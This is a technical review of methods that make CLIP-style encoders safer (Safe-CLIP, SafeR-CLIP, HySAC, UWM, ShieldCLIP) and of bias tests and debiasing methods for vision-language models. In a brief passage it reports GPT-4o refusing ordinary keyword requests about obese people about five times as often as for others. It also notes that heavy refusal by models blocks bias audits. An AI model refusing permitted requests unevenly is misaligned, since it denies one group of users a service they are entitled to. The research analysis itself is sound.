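Safe-CLIP seemed to lose no performance in its own tests. It matched safe captions with their pictures better than CLIP did, probably because both the training and the test photographs came from COCO. But *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) measured zero-shot accuracy on 11 standard image datasets and found an average of 74.3% for CLIP and 52.2% for Safe-CLIP. On a test with 102 kinds of flower, accuracy fell from 77.7% to 43.6%.

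A control model trained only on ViSU's safe pairs, with the preservation losses, averaged 67.3%. About 7 of the 22 points therefore came from further training on a narrow set of photographs, and the other 15 came from adding redirection.

The size of the loss also depends on the test. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025) used five collections, only one of which was among the 11. CLIP averaged 59.7% on these and Safe-CLIP 59.8%. Safe-CLIP lost almost 7 points on CIFAR-10, a test of everyday objects and animals, but gained on two collections where CLIP scored only about 20%. Redirection therefore does not always cause a drop as large as 22 points, but that drop is a warning for anyone who needs to distinguish many fine categories.

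Yousaf and colleagues attribute the damage to two features of the training. First, Safe-CLIP assigns each unsafe item a single safe partner, which is often a poor match. For example, ViSU pairs a caption about a gun on a table next to a child with one about a cake on a table next to fruit. A caption about a child sitting at a table with food would be closer. Second, the contrastive loss treats every other safe caption in the batch as a mismatch, so if the closer caption is in the same batch, the loss pushes the gun picture away from it.

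### Moving to the nearest safe meaning

SafeR-CLIP replaces the contrastive redirection loss with one that ignores the rest of the batch. For an unsafe picture, let $s_u$ be its similarity to its own unsafe caption and $s_s$ its similarity to the safe caption. The loss for this picture is

$$\ell=\log\left(1+e^{\,s_u-s_s}\right)$$

If the unsafe similarity is 0.30 and the safe one 0.20, the difference is 0.10 and the loss is 0.744. If training changes them to 0.15 and 0.28, the difference is −0.13 and the loss is 0.630. Equal similarities would give a loss of 0.693. The slope of the loss falls only from 0.525 to 0.468, so training keeps lowering the difference almost as strongly after the safe similarity exceeds the unsafe one. Unsafe captions have a corresponding loss with the roles of text and picture swapped.

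SafeR-CLIP also pairs each unsafe caption with a new safe caption and picture. Before training, it uses CLIP's original text encoder to compare the unsafe caption with all the safe ones, and picks the most similar one together with its picture. Training begins with the closest pairs and adds more distant ones in the second and third rounds.

ViSU's mismatched pairs are a problem for testing as well. If a model returns the child at the table for the gun caption, the test counts this as a failure. Yousaf and colleagues therefore built NSFWCaps, with 1,000 sets in which the unsafe caption differs from the safe one in only a detail, such as a handgun added next to a vase of flowers. The average similarity between safe and unsafe captions, measured with a separate text encoder, is 0.81 in NSFWCaps and 0.62 in ViSU.

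The table gives the percentage of queries for which the right partner came first, and the average zero-shot accuracy. Higher is better throughout.

| Test | CLIP | DataComp | CLIP trained on safe pairs | Safe-CLIP | SafeR-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViSU, safe caption to safe picture | 36.8 | 46.7 | 54.5 | 49.1 | 52.0 |
| ViSU, safe picture to safe caption | 39.9 | 47.0 | 54.9 | 48.8 | 51.5 |
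| ViSU, unsafe caption to safe picture | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 14.5 | 27.9 |
| ViSU, unsafe picture to safe caption | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 23.8 | 24.6 |
| NSFWCaps, safe caption to safe picture | 69.6 | 79.0 | 78.9 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| NSFWCaps, safe picture to safe caption | 73.4 | 80.3 | 79.1 | 76.7 | 78.1 |
| NSFWCaps, unsafe caption to safe picture | 3.8 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 35.4 | 79.5 |
| NSFWCaps, unsafe picture to safe caption | 7.9 | 12.9 | 13.1 | 47.1 | 72.3 |
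| Zero-shot accuracy, 11 collections | 74.3 | not reported | 67.3 | 52.2 | 60.2 |

SafeR-CLIP recovered 8.0 of the 22 points. It cut the drop caused by redirection, measured against the model trained only on safe pairs, from 15 points to 7. The new loss function accounted for 4.2 of the 8.0 points, the nearest-partner rule for 2.2 and the gradual schedule for 1.6. The new loss function also produced the whole gain for unsafe captions on ViSU.

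The 79.5% on NSFWCaps shows what the method can do under favourable conditions, since a real search collection seldom contains a safe twin for every unsafe query. On real unsafe pictures, the share of unsafe first results fell as follows:

| Query and source | CLIP | DataComp | CLIP trained on safe pairs | Safe-CLIP | SafeR-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, NudeNet pictures | 99.6 | 89.5 | 97.0 | 43.1 | 27.0 |
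| Text, web pictures | 98.8 | 89.4 | 95.7 | 41.1 | 37.2 |
| Text, SMID pictures | 97.0 | 93.5 | 87.6 | 26.6 | 16.9 |
| NudeNet picture, captions | 94.1 | 87.0 | 93.7 | 13.0 | 10.7 |
| Web picture, captions | 91.6 | 82.1 | 91.1 | 21.1 | 18.5 |
| SMID picture, captions | 96.3 | 87.6 | 88.3 | 14.2 | 3.1 |

When Stable Diffusion was given I2P prompts, 16.1% of its pictures were unsafe with Safe-CLIP and 16.0% with SafeR-CLIP, compared with 37.1% with the original encoder. When LLaVA captioned NudeNet pictures, 25.4% of its captions were NSFW with SafeR-CLIP, compared with 31.5% with Safe-CLIP. SafeR-CLIP's main advantage over Safe-CLIP is that it damages the model less.

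SigLIP, the encoder family behind several recent models, also lost zero-shot accuracy, which fell from 83.8% to 71.3% with Safe-CLIP's training and to 76.6% with SafeR-CLIP's. Yousaf and colleagues put the retrained SigLIP encoder into LLaVA-OneVision, a newer model that answers questions about pictures. Its unsafe output for NudeNet pictures fell from 19.6% to 9.4%, while its scores on three general tests fell by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

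### Innocent searches

The tests above mostly measure what happens after an unsafe query. *Safe Vision-Language Models via Unsafe Weights Manipulation* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens after a safe one. Its measures, called SafeGround, use sets of two pictures and two captions, with one safe and one unsafe of each. They check whether each picture scores higher with the safe caption than with the unsafe one, and whether each caption scores higher with the safe picture than with the unsafe one. The strictest measure counts a set only if the safe option scores higher in all four comparisons. Unlike the tests with partners, SafeGround doesn't penalise a model for choosing a different safe picture.

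Safe-CLIP selected the safe option more often than CLIP did for unsafe queries but less often for safe ones, where its score fell by 23% for captions and 5.9% for pictures. D'Incà and colleagues suspect that retraining made the model lose useful knowledge.

A more direct cause may be the aim of redirection itself. Suppose a search collection holds a picture of a vase of flowers and another of the same vase next to a handgun. For the query "a vase of flowers", CLIP might give the plain picture 0.30 and the one with the gun 0.26, because the query doesn't mention a gun. Perfect redirection would move the second picture's vector to the position of the first. Both would then score 0.30, and the search could return either. Removing unsafe pictures from the collection beforehand would prevent this, but finding them would require another model.

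Redirection can also make descriptions false. *ShieldCLIP* gives the example of a photograph of a sink full of what looks like blood. With its original encoder, LLaVA produced a caption that included the blood and a possible injury. With Safe-CLIP, the caption described murky water, and with ShieldCLIP, a red and white sink. The last two captions are less disturbing, but they leave out the apparent blood, which might call for action.

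### Recognising harm instead of forgetting it

In 2025, Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues proposed HySAC (Hyperbolic Safety-Aware CLIP), which keeps unsafe content distinct from safe content by encoding safety as distance from a central point. Ordinary CLIP can't do this because it scales all its vectors to the same length.

HySAC places the vectors in hyperbolic space, where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This suits hierarchies, with a few general ideas near the centre and many special cases further out. Training arranges the four kinds of item in this order, from the centre outwards:

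safe captions → safe pictures → unsafe captions → unsafe pictures

A caption counts as more general than a picture because many pictures fit the same caption. An unsafe caption counts as a special case of a safe scene because it adds something, such as the handgun next to the vase. This second assumption fits NSFWCaps better than ViSU, the dataset used to train HySAC. Another ViSU pair matches a man on a snowboard with a man stealing from a cash register, which is a different scene rather than a special case of the first.

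The training enforces the order with cones. Each point $q$ has a cone that opens away from the centre, and its special cases should lie inside. Half the cone's opening angle is

$$\omega(q)=\sin^{-1}\left(\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{\kappa}\,\lVert \tilde q\rVert}\right)$$

Here $\kappa$ sets how strongly the space curves, and $\lVert\tilde q\rVert$ grows with distance from the centre. With $\kappa=1$, a point at $\lVert\tilde q\rVert=0.4$ has a half-angle of 30 degrees, and a point at 1.0 has one of about 11.5 degrees, so general ideas get wider cones. If a special case lies at an angle $\phi$ from the cone's axis, the loss is

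$$\max(0,\ \phi-\omega(q))$$

The loss penalizes an item only for the angle by which it falls outside the cone. If the cone extends 30 degrees from its axis, an item 40 degrees from the axis is penalized for 10 degrees. Other contrastive losses keep matching captions and pictures close.

An operator can then use the encoder as a classifier by treating items beyond a chosen distance from the centre as unsafe. To redirect an unsafe query, the software moves its vector towards the centre until it reaches the typical distance of safe items. This keeps the vector's direction, which should preserve the query's subject. The software can also move a query outwards to find unsafe material, for example for a moderator, but the team planned to leave that function out of the public release.

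On ViSU's mixed test collection, HySAC did better at both tasks. The figures are percentages of queries for which the named partner came first.

| Query and target | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | HySAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe caption to safe picture | 2.0 | 8.0 | 30.5 |
| Unsafe picture to safe caption | 4.6 | 19.1 | 42.1 |
| Unsafe caption to unsafe picture | 68.4 | 47.7 | 81.1 |
| Unsafe picture to unsafe caption | 67.1 | 32.1 | 80.5 |

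Safe-CLIP kept more unsafe associations than its description suggests, since an unsafe caption still returned its own unsafe picture first almost half the time. HySAC's results were partly due to software that moved each query towards the region it was supposed to search. Neither hyperbolic space nor HySAC's design explains the gain alone. Safe-CLIP's losses in hyperbolic space brought only 5.1% of unsafe captions to their safe picture, and HySAC's design in ordinary space brought 2.1%.

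With real unsafe pictures, HySAC usually returned fewer unsafe results than Safe-CLIP. When the query was a SMID picture, 2.1% of HySAC's first results were unsafe, compared with 34.4% for Safe-CLIP. For text queries against SMID, HySAC did slightly worse, with 19.9% compared with 16.6%. The real pictures had no matching safe alternatives, so any safe result counted as a success, even if it was irrelevant to the query.

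HySAC's classification results are weaker than they look. It reached 99.5% accuracy on NudeNet's pictures and 78.9% on a mixed set of nudity, violence and firearms, ahead of five other classifiers on both, but it used a different distance threshold for each. The threshold that gave 99.5% on NudeNet gave only 59.7% on the mixed set, and the one that worked best on the mixed set gave 89.2% on NudeNet, behind two of the other classifiers. The error rates reported for the mixed set are also inconsistent with the 78.9% accuracy, because a classifier that misses 6.8% of unsafe pictures and flags 16.5% of safe ones must be right at least 83.5% of the time.

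The safe pictures in the mixed set also contain no people, so the test can't show whether HySAC flags ordinary pictures of women too often, as some other NSFW classifiers do.

HySAC kept CLIP's accuracy on the five collections mentioned earlier, averaging 62.7%, but nobody reported its results on the 11 collections used for SafeR-CLIP. Recognition is the better technical choice for search and moderation, where distinguishing safe from unsafe content is useful in itself. Redirection is easier to add to an existing generator. Stable Diffusion can use Safe-CLIP's encoder without changes, but it would need to be modified to use HySAC's hyperbolic vectors.

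### Editing the weights without training

D'Incà and colleagues tried to avoid the damage from retraining with a method called Unsafe Weights Manipulation (UWM). It needs example pictures and captions, but no training. The software runs safe and unsafe examples through each encoder and estimates how much information flows through every weight, using the size of the weight and the strength of the signals that reach it. It then divides the estimate for unsafe examples by the one for safe examples:

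$$\Phi=\frac{\Phi^{\text{unsafe}}}{\Phi^{\text{safe}}}$$

A weight with estimates of 0.6 and 0.2 gets a ratio of 3. A weight with 0.9 for both gets a ratio of 1, so UWM would not change it even though it carries more information. For the text encoder, the software also multiplies the ratio by the size of the weight. It then reverses the sign of a small share of top-scoring weights, so that a contribution of +0.4 becomes −0.4. Pruning methods normally set such weights to zero.

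D'Incà and colleagues report that UWM consistently made models safer on unsafe queries, did better than Safe-CLIP on safe ones and preserved more knowledge. Yousaf and colleagues say its safety gains are limited and don't carry over well between tasks, but they left UWM out of their comparison tables. UWM seems the better choice when a developer can't retrain the model or must preserve most of its accuracy.

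*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) goes further by using no example data. It splits CLIP's weight matrices into singular vectors, the separate directions along which a matrix acts, and has a language model score how closely each relates to seven kinds of unsafe content. It removes vectors that score 4 or more by setting their singular value to 0. Oddly, it makes a more drastic change to the more doubtful cases, those that score 3, by setting their value to −1, which reverses their effect.

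### Labelling pictures and captions separately

*ShieldCLIP* identifies another fault in Safe-CLIP's training data, in which every generated picture and caption was treated as unsafe. A caption about fraud, for example, may lead to a picture of an ordinary office. Poppi and colleagues labelled pictures and captions separately in a new collection of 195,000 sets. Both were unsafe in only 52.3% of the generated pairs, only the caption was unsafe in 30.5%, only the picture in 8.4%, and neither in 8.8%. Software assigned the labels, and people who checked 1,000 pairs agreed with 86% of the caption labels and 81% of the picture labels.

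ShieldCLIP redirects only the images and captions labelled unsafe and holds the others in place. If a safe caption is paired with an unsafe image, training moves only the image's embedding. If both are unsafe, an additional loss keeps their embeddings matched as they move.

The ViSU columns below give the percentage of unsafe queries whose first result was harmful. The last column gives the percentage of unsafe pictures among those Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from I2P prompts.

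| Encoder | ViSU, text query | ViSU, picture query | I2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 90.9 | 90.5 | 38.1 |
| Safe-CLIP | 51.4 | 57.7 | 21.8 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 37.1 | 17.7 | 16.8 |
| HySAC | 18.7 | 74.9 | not tested |
| ShieldCLIP | 14.4 | 22.6 | 3.5 |

HySAC's 74.9% conflicts with its own paper, in which 42.1% of queries of the same kind returned the right safe caption first. The two tests must have differed, perhaps in how they moved the queries.

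The new study's comparison on real pictures is even less reliable. Its figures for CLIP match those in the Safe-CLIP paper, and its figures for HySAC match those in HySAC's paper, but those two papers used different tests. For text queries against NudeNet pictures, the same CLIP model returned an unsafe picture first 57.1% of the time in one paper and 21.8% in the other. The choice of unsafe captions probably explains part of this difference, since Safe-CLIP's test used only sexual captions for the nude pictures and HySAC's used captions of every kind. SafeR-CLIP's paper gives a third figure for CLIP, 99.6%. It also reports that SafeR-CLIP returned harmful text for 10.7% of NudeNet pictures, while the new study reports 70.3%. These rates can be used to compare models within one test but not across papers.

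The evidence on image generation is stronger. LlavaGuard, a classifier that was not used to label the training data, flagged 24.8% of the images generated from I2P prompts as unsafe with the original encoder, 11.5% with Safe-CLIP and 1.8% with ShieldCLIP. Both the new data and the new losses contributed. By the original classifiers, the unsafe share was 8.1% with Safe-CLIP's losses and the new data, 7.4% with ShieldCLIP's losses and the old data, and 3.5% with ShieldCLIP's losses and the new data. DES, which retrains only the text encoder, came close at 3.9%.

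Making ShieldCLIP safer still lowers the quality of generated pictures. With more weight on preservation, text queries on the new collection returned a harmful picture first 18.9% of the time. This fell to 3.5% at the chosen setting and 1.5% with more weight on redirection. Across the same three settings, the FID score, which measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, worsened from 15.1 to 17.8 and then 19.6.

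A safer encoder also doesn't stop a generator from becoming less safe with later training. *No Safe Dose* (2026) compares two image generators, one with Safe-CLIP's text encoder and one with an ordinary encoder. After 1,000 steps of further training on about 3,100 pictures, the share of unsafe output rose by about nine percentage points in both.

### Stereotypes remain untested

The tests of Safe-CLIP, SafeR-CLIP and HySAC did not measure stereotypes about people, and neither do UWM's SafeGround measures or ShieldCLIP's search and generation tests. SMID includes pictures of discrimination, but the tests measure only whether a model returns such pictures, not whether it places a Middle Eastern face near the word "terrorist".

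There is little reason to expect redirection to remove these associations. A portrait and the caption "a photo of a nurse" both count as safe, so the preservation losses keep their embeddings close to where CLIP put them. This tends to preserve any link CLIP made between nurses and women.

Redirection might even make some insulting labels more common. Suppose a portrait of a male teacher scores 0.24 for "a photo of a teacher", 0.21 for "a photo of a terrorist" and 0.25 for "a photo of a man". A classifier with only the first two captions on its list picks "teacher". If training treats "terrorist" as violent text and moves that caption's vector to the position of "a photo of a man", the caption scores 0.25, so the classifier picks it and still outputs the word "terrorist". This example is invented and the effect is untested, but a developer could check for it by measuring the harm rate before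 and after redirection.

ShieldCLIP's longer list of harms includes a new category, "discrimination", based on concepts such as "transphobia" and "homophobia" but also "LGBTQ+ individuals", which names a group of people rather than a harm. A classifier still decides whether each generated caption is unsafe, so captions that mention gay or transgender people won't necessarily be labelled unsafe. But if the classifier mislabels them, training will pull them towards captions that don't mention these people. Katzman and colleagues count this kind of erasure as a representational harm, and a lower rate of unsafe results would not reveal it. A simple first check would be to compare the results of a search for "a gay couple at their wedding" before and after training.

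## Testing and correcting models that write or draw

CLIP scores every caption on a list, so an auditor can always compare the scores between groups. A model that writes can refuse to answer, reply that the picture doesn't show enough, or give a friendly description in which only the adjectives depend on the person's race. A count of harmful labels would miss all of this, so tests of written output look for toxic passages, words that appear more often for one group, refusals, and guesses where the right answer is "unknown".

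### The same scene with different people

Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) ran the largest early test of this kind in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*. They used 171,000 synthetic counterfactual images. For instance, a doctor's apparent race, gender, age or build changes from picture to picture while the room and pose stay the same. Five open-weight models (LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, BakLLaVA, LLaVA-Gemma and InstructBLIP) wrote more than 57 million responses to prompts such as a request for five keywords about the person. The researchers also tested GPT-4o on a smaller sample.

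Perspective API gave each response a toxicity score between 0 and 1. For a set of matching pictures with scores $t_g$, the main measure is

$$\text{MaxToxicity}=\max_g t_g-\min_g t_g$$

If three versions of the doctor lead to scores of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.45, MaxToxicity is 0.40. Average MaxToxicity was mostly low, but the worst sets scored much higher. When the larger LLaVA-1.5 model wrote keywords for pictures that varied in gender and physical traits, the average was 0.20, and one set in ten reached about 0.39 or more. GPT-4o's figures were 0.08 and 0.18.

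A gap between the highest and lowest score can never be negative, so chance differences between responses raise it even in an unbiased model. It also doesn't show which group's pictures led to the toxic text. Howard and colleagues therefore looked at the worst tenth of the sets. In sets that varied race and gender, pictures of Black people led to 40% to 50% of the most toxic responses. In sets that varied gender and physical traits, pictures of obese people led to 60% to 80%. When the team used real photographs, all the models also wrote their most toxic text about Black people.

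To find stereotypes that are not toxic, the team looked for words that a model used unusually often for one group. The usual measure, pointwise mutual information, compares how often a word $w$ appears in descriptions of group $g$ with how often it appears overall:

$$\text{PMI}(w,g)=\log\frac{p(w\mid g)}{p(w)}$$

GPT-4o then picked out the words that reinforce a stereotype, and human reviewers agreed with 82% of its choices. BakLLaVA's list included "studious" and "reserved" for young Asians and "lazy" and "unprofessional" for obese Latinos. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 model gave "terrorist" as a keyword for a Middle Eastern person. A toxicity filter might catch "terrorist" but not "studious", which isn't a toxic word.

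Some of this bias comes from the language model rather than the image encoder. The team replaced each picture with a sentence naming the person's group and occupation and gave it to the underlying language models. Their MaxToxicity scores correlated with those of the full models at between 0.50 and 0.77, though most models were more toxic with pictures than their language models were with text. The correlation fits the weak link that Ramos and colleagues found between encoder bias and written output, since correcting only the encoder leaves the language model unchanged.

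GPT-4o's low scores also have a less favorable explanation, which is that it refused 4% to 6% of the keyword requests when the picture showed an obese person, about five times its rate for other people. The refusals may have come from a filter that blocked toxic answers. If so, the filter prevented insults but made the service less useful for one group, and a test that excludes refusals would measure only the improvement.

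### Faithful answers can still be biased

Synthetic scenes make comparisons easier to control, but users also ask about real pictures. In *Bias in the Picture*, Narayanan, Khazaie and Raza (2025) wrote 1,343 open-ended questions about news photographs and put them to 15 models, including Gemini 2.0, Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-4. GPT-4o graded the answers for bias (lower is better) and faithfulness to the picture (higher is better).

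One might expect a model that sticks to what the picture shows to make fewer assumptions about people. The results point the other way:

| Model | Faithfulness | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 81.7 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 79.0 | 15.2 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 78.7 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 69.0 | 9.5 |
| PaliGemma | 67.9 | 19.6 |
| Aya Vision | 56.8 | 9.8 |

The three most faithful models had the second, third and fourth highest bias scores of all 15. Across the published list, the correlation between faithfulness and bias is about 0.52. Narayanan and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-VL tends not to mention demographic traits, which lowers its bias score but makes its answers less informative. A model that says more about the people in a picture has more chances to add something the picture doesn't show.

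The scores depend heavily on GPT-4o, which graded both qualities and may share stereotypes with the models it graded. The team had people check its judgments, but a difference of one or two points between models probably means little.

### Testing models that refuse

Many bias tests ask directly about the person in the picture, for example whether a woman in an office is a CEO or a secretary, but recent models often refuse to answer. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) sampled 300 prompts from each of four such benchmarks for *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100% of the time, GPT-5 49% to 97%, and three open-weight models between 35% and 94%.

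These figures include answers such as "unsure". That answer is correct when a question can't be answered from the picture, so a high refusal rate is partly a good sign. But it leaves auditors with too few answers to calculate a difference between groups.

The team's solution was to ask for things unrelated to the person in the photo. They gave each model a FairFace portrait, told it that the user had attached a photo of themselves, and asked for a short story about an imaginary person, an explanation of a term such as "entropy", or the answer to an exam question. None of the models refused these requests. A face doesn't show what someone knows or likes, so the jobs in the stories and the difficulty of the explanations shouldn't depend on it.

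For the stories, a language model extracts each character's job, education, personality and so on. With two genders, the bias score for a particular job comes down to

$$100\times\lvert p_{\text{women}}-p_{\text{men}}\rvert$$

where $p_{\text{women}}$ is the share of the stories featuring that job that the model wrote for female users. If 65% of the fictional nurses appear in stories for women, the score for "nurse" is 30. The final figure averages over all jobs and other traits.

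GPT-5 scored 14.5 for gender, which corresponds to a typical split of 57 to 43. The worst of the 20 models, InternVL3.5-14B, scored 48.0, or 74 to 26. The four proprietary models averaged 19.0 across gender and race, and the 16 open-weight models averaged 29.3. GPT-4o wrote about mechanics for men and nurses for women.

Chance inflates these scores. If a model wrote ten stories about plumbers and chose each plumber's gender by coin toss, the score for "plumber" would average about 25. With 100 stories, it would average about 8. The published formula doesn't correct for this, and it gives rare jobs the same weight as common ones, so a model that writes more varied stories can look more biased. The direction of the differences is better evidence, because chance alone wouldn't consistently make mechanics men.

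Scores on the three tasks were only weakly correlated, with correlations from −0.11 to 0.21, and exam answers showed very small differences (0.5 for GPT-5 on gender). A developer of a tutoring service therefore needs to test a model's explanations, regardless of how it scores on stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 were the newest proprietary models in the study. Their makers have since released other models, and these scores can't be applied to them.

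### When "unknown" is the right answer

*Melange* (Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet, 2026) counts a refusal to guess as success. It starts from BBQ, a set of written questions in which two people appear and the text doesn't say which of them the question is about. In one, a high-school student and an older adult give interviews about technology, and the correct answer to who is out of touch with modern times is "unknown".

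*Melange* replaces the description of the two people with a picture. An image generator drew the characters and the scenes separately, and software combined them, matching the two characters by age, gender and race except where one of these was the subject of the test. This gave 126,400 pictures for 12,640 scenarios about age, gender, appearance, wealth, race, religion and disability. The team compared how often 23 open-weight models chose "unknown" with text alone and with the picture:

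| Model | Text | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 94% | 80% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 96% | 54% |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 92% | 79% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 91% | 38% |

Every model guessed more often when shown images of the people than when given text about them, by 29 percentage points on average. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the best text score of all 23 models, so a developer who tested only with text might have chosen it, even though it guesses almost half the time when shown images.

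Rezaei and colleagues suspect its sparse design, in which only some of the weights are active for each word. But in their own table, the sparse InternVL3.5-30B-A3B did much better than the ordinary 38B model from the same family, which is a reason to doubt that explanation. Size doesn't explain the differences either, since larger models did better in the Qwen2.5-VL family but not consistently in InternVL3.5.

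When asked which person looked wealthier, older and so on, seven of the models were each right 90% to 93% of the time, so poor visual recognition doesn't explain their answers to the questions about character and behaviour. LLaVA-OneVision-7B was as good at recognizing these traits as Qwen2.5-VL-72B, yet it almost never answered "unknown" to those questions.

None of the benchmark's questions can be answered from the picture, so a model that always answered "unknown" would get a perfect score. A developer therefore also needs a test of ordinary questions with clear answers.

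### How a metric hid the stereotypes

When the models did guess, they named the group that the stereotype concerns at an average rate of 0.496 across all models and settings, which is close to chance. This rate alone doesn't show whether they followed stereotypes, because *Melange* asks each question in a negative and a positive form, and the stereotyped answer changes with the form.

Take two scenarios from the benchmark, one with an older adult and a student and one with a woman and a man who are late for a board meeting. Suppose a model follows the stereotype every time:

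| Question | Group the stereotype concerns | Model's answer | Names that group? | Fits the stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is out of touch with modern times? | Older people | Older adult | Yes | Yes |
| Who is up to date with modern times? | Older people | Student | No | Yes |
| Who was the secretary? | Women | Woman | Yes | Yes |
| Who was the board chair? | Women | Man | No | Yes |

All four of the model's answers are stereotypes, but it names the stereotyped group in two of them, a rate of 0.5. A model that contradicted the stereotype every time would also score 0.5, and one that guessed at random would score about 0.5, so the measure can't distinguish the three.

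When Rezaei and colleagues accounted for the form of the question, the average rose to 0.770 (range 0.591 to 0.985). Random guessing would give 0.5. The rate was higher with text (0.853) than with pictures alone (0.725). The rates for negative and positive questions, 0.90 and 0.74, are hard to reconcile with an average of 0.770, so the evidence only supports a figure of about three quarters. The calculation also leaves out wealth and covers only 27% of the questions about race.

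This rate covers only the questions where a model guesses, so how often it guesses also matters. If both models followed stereotypes in 72.5% of their guesses, users would get a stereotyped answer to about 68% of all the picture questions from LLaVA-OneVision-7B and about 11% from Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

### Asking for unbiased answers

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt, but it hasn't worked well. Howard and colleagues tried five instructions, including a reminder that people should not be judged on their race, gender, age or body type. The best one lowered the 90th percentile of MaxToxicity from 0.39 to 0.18 for the larger LLaVA-1.5 model. All five raised it for LLaVA-Gemma, and an instruction that helped most models did little for BakLLaVA.

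Similar wording barely changed the stories in the test with users' photos, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gender score fell from 27.3 to 25.2. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *GGSS* that in one version of LLaVA-1.6, a fairness instruction increased the differences between races in answers about a person's salary or education by 85%.

Prompting a model to address its own bias has mixed effects. In *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two such prompts on questions where the model chooses between occupations such as lawyer and legal secretary. Telling the model to remove the bias from its first answer made gender bias worse in two of three models. Telling it to explain possible biases before answering reduced bias in all three, for example from 23.2% to 13.6% in LLaVA-1.5. But this second prompt also lowered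 accuracy on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, by almost nine points on average.

Prompts are still worth trying because they don't require access to the model's weights, which customers of proprietary models don't have. But the results don't support choosing an instruction without testing it on the specific model and task.

### Training on counterexamples

Retraining can change a model's behavior without any special prompt. In *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs*, Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) generated about 60,000 counterfactual images covering 18 concepts, including "compassionate", "weapon user", "good student" and "earning money". Earlier collections of this size mostly covered occupations.

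Plain training on such a balanced collection treats every picture alike. Cheng and colleagues argued that a model which already links nurses with women needs more than balance. Their method gives extra weight to the cases that the model neglects. Before training, they measure

$$\text{Skew}(a,c)=\log\frac{\text{share of group }a\text{ among pictures the model labels }c}{\text{share of group }a\text{ among pictures that show }c}$$

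A positive skew means the model gives the label to this group too readily. The method multiplies each picture's training loss by $e^{-\text{Skew}}$ and also changes how often the picture appears.

Suppose the skew for "nurse" is 0.7 for women and −0.7 for men. Each picture of a female nurse then has a weight of 0.50 and about a 59% chance of staying in the training set. Each picture of a male nurse has a weight of 2.01, and half of these pictures appear twice. With weighting and resampling combined, a picture of a male nurse has on average about ten times as much influence on training as a picture of a female nurse. The skew is measured again before each pass through the data, so this imbalance should shrink as the model improves.

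On FairFace portraits, which were not part of the training, the results for the highest and lowest skew per concept were these (0 is parity):

| Model | Highest: before | Plain training | Weighted training | Lowest: before | Plain training | Weighted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.40 | −2.88 | −1.02 | −0.86 |
| LLaVA-13B | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.38 | −3.36 | −1.31 | −0.71 |
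| Qwen-VL-7B | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.26 | −1.63 | −1.39 | −0.77 |
| Bunny-8B | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.26 | −1.14 | −1.00 | −0.90 |

These figures are logarithms, so the remaining gaps are larger than they look. Before training, Qwen-VL-7B gave the most favoured group a label about 2.3 times as often as it would at parity, and training reduced this to 1.3 times. The most neglected group went from about 20% of the parity rate to 46%. Scores on three general tests fell by at most half a point, and a training run took around 18 GPU-hours.

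The gains didn't always transfer. On an older set of counterfactual images about occupations, Bunny-8B's highest skew fell only from 0.61 to 0.55. The supplement to *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs* reports that retraining the whole model worked better than retraining only the language part or only the vision part. This fits the evidence that both parts contribute to the bias.

A deeper problem is that the test question requires the model to consider the face's race, gender and age, then choose whether the person is, say, pleasant or unpleasant, which a portrait can't show. The method makes the model spread its guesses more evenly, but *Melange* would count every one of those guesses as a failure. A developer who wants a model to answer that it can't tell would need training examples with that answer.

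### Averaging over imagined versions of a person

Xiao and colleagues' method, Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding (CED), intervenes while the model writes, without changing its weights. It needs 1,000 labelled pictures of each group. Simple classifiers use these pictures to learn the direction in the image encoder's vectors that separates, for example, women from men.

When a user submits a photograph of a man, CED shifts the photograph's vectors along this direction to imitate a picture of a woman in the same scene. The language model then processes both versions. For each word it generates, CED finds the middle or later layer where the two versions' predictions differ most and combines the predictions there. CED excludes words that were unlikely for the original picture, so the altered version can't introduce something completely out of place.

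Suppose the model would continue a caption with "doctor" 80% of the time and "nurse" 20% of the time for the man, but 40% and 60% for the imagined woman. Combining the two predictions with equal weight gives about 62% for "doctor" and 38% for "nurse". If the shift worked perfectly in both directions, a photograph of the woman would produce the same two predictions, so her gender would no longer affect the word.

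The team asked three models to describe 700 real photographs of people in seven occupations. The stereotype score below is the difference between genders in how often stereotyped words appear, multiplied by 1,000. The sentiment gap is the difference in how positive the descriptions are.

| Model | Stereotype score: before | After | Sentiment gap: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 9.34 | 5.27 | 1.74% | 0.54% |
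| Qwen3-VL | 11.68 | 6.50 | 2.40% | 0.90% |
| InternVL2 | 9.28 | 6.80 | 1.66% | 0.56% |

On average, the stereotype score fell by 38% and the sentiment gap by 66%. Accuracy on MMBench fell by about one point on average, but by more than two for Qwen3-VL. The team used a tenth of the test data to choose the strength of the shift for each model and benchmark, so the effect could be weaker on a task without such tuning.

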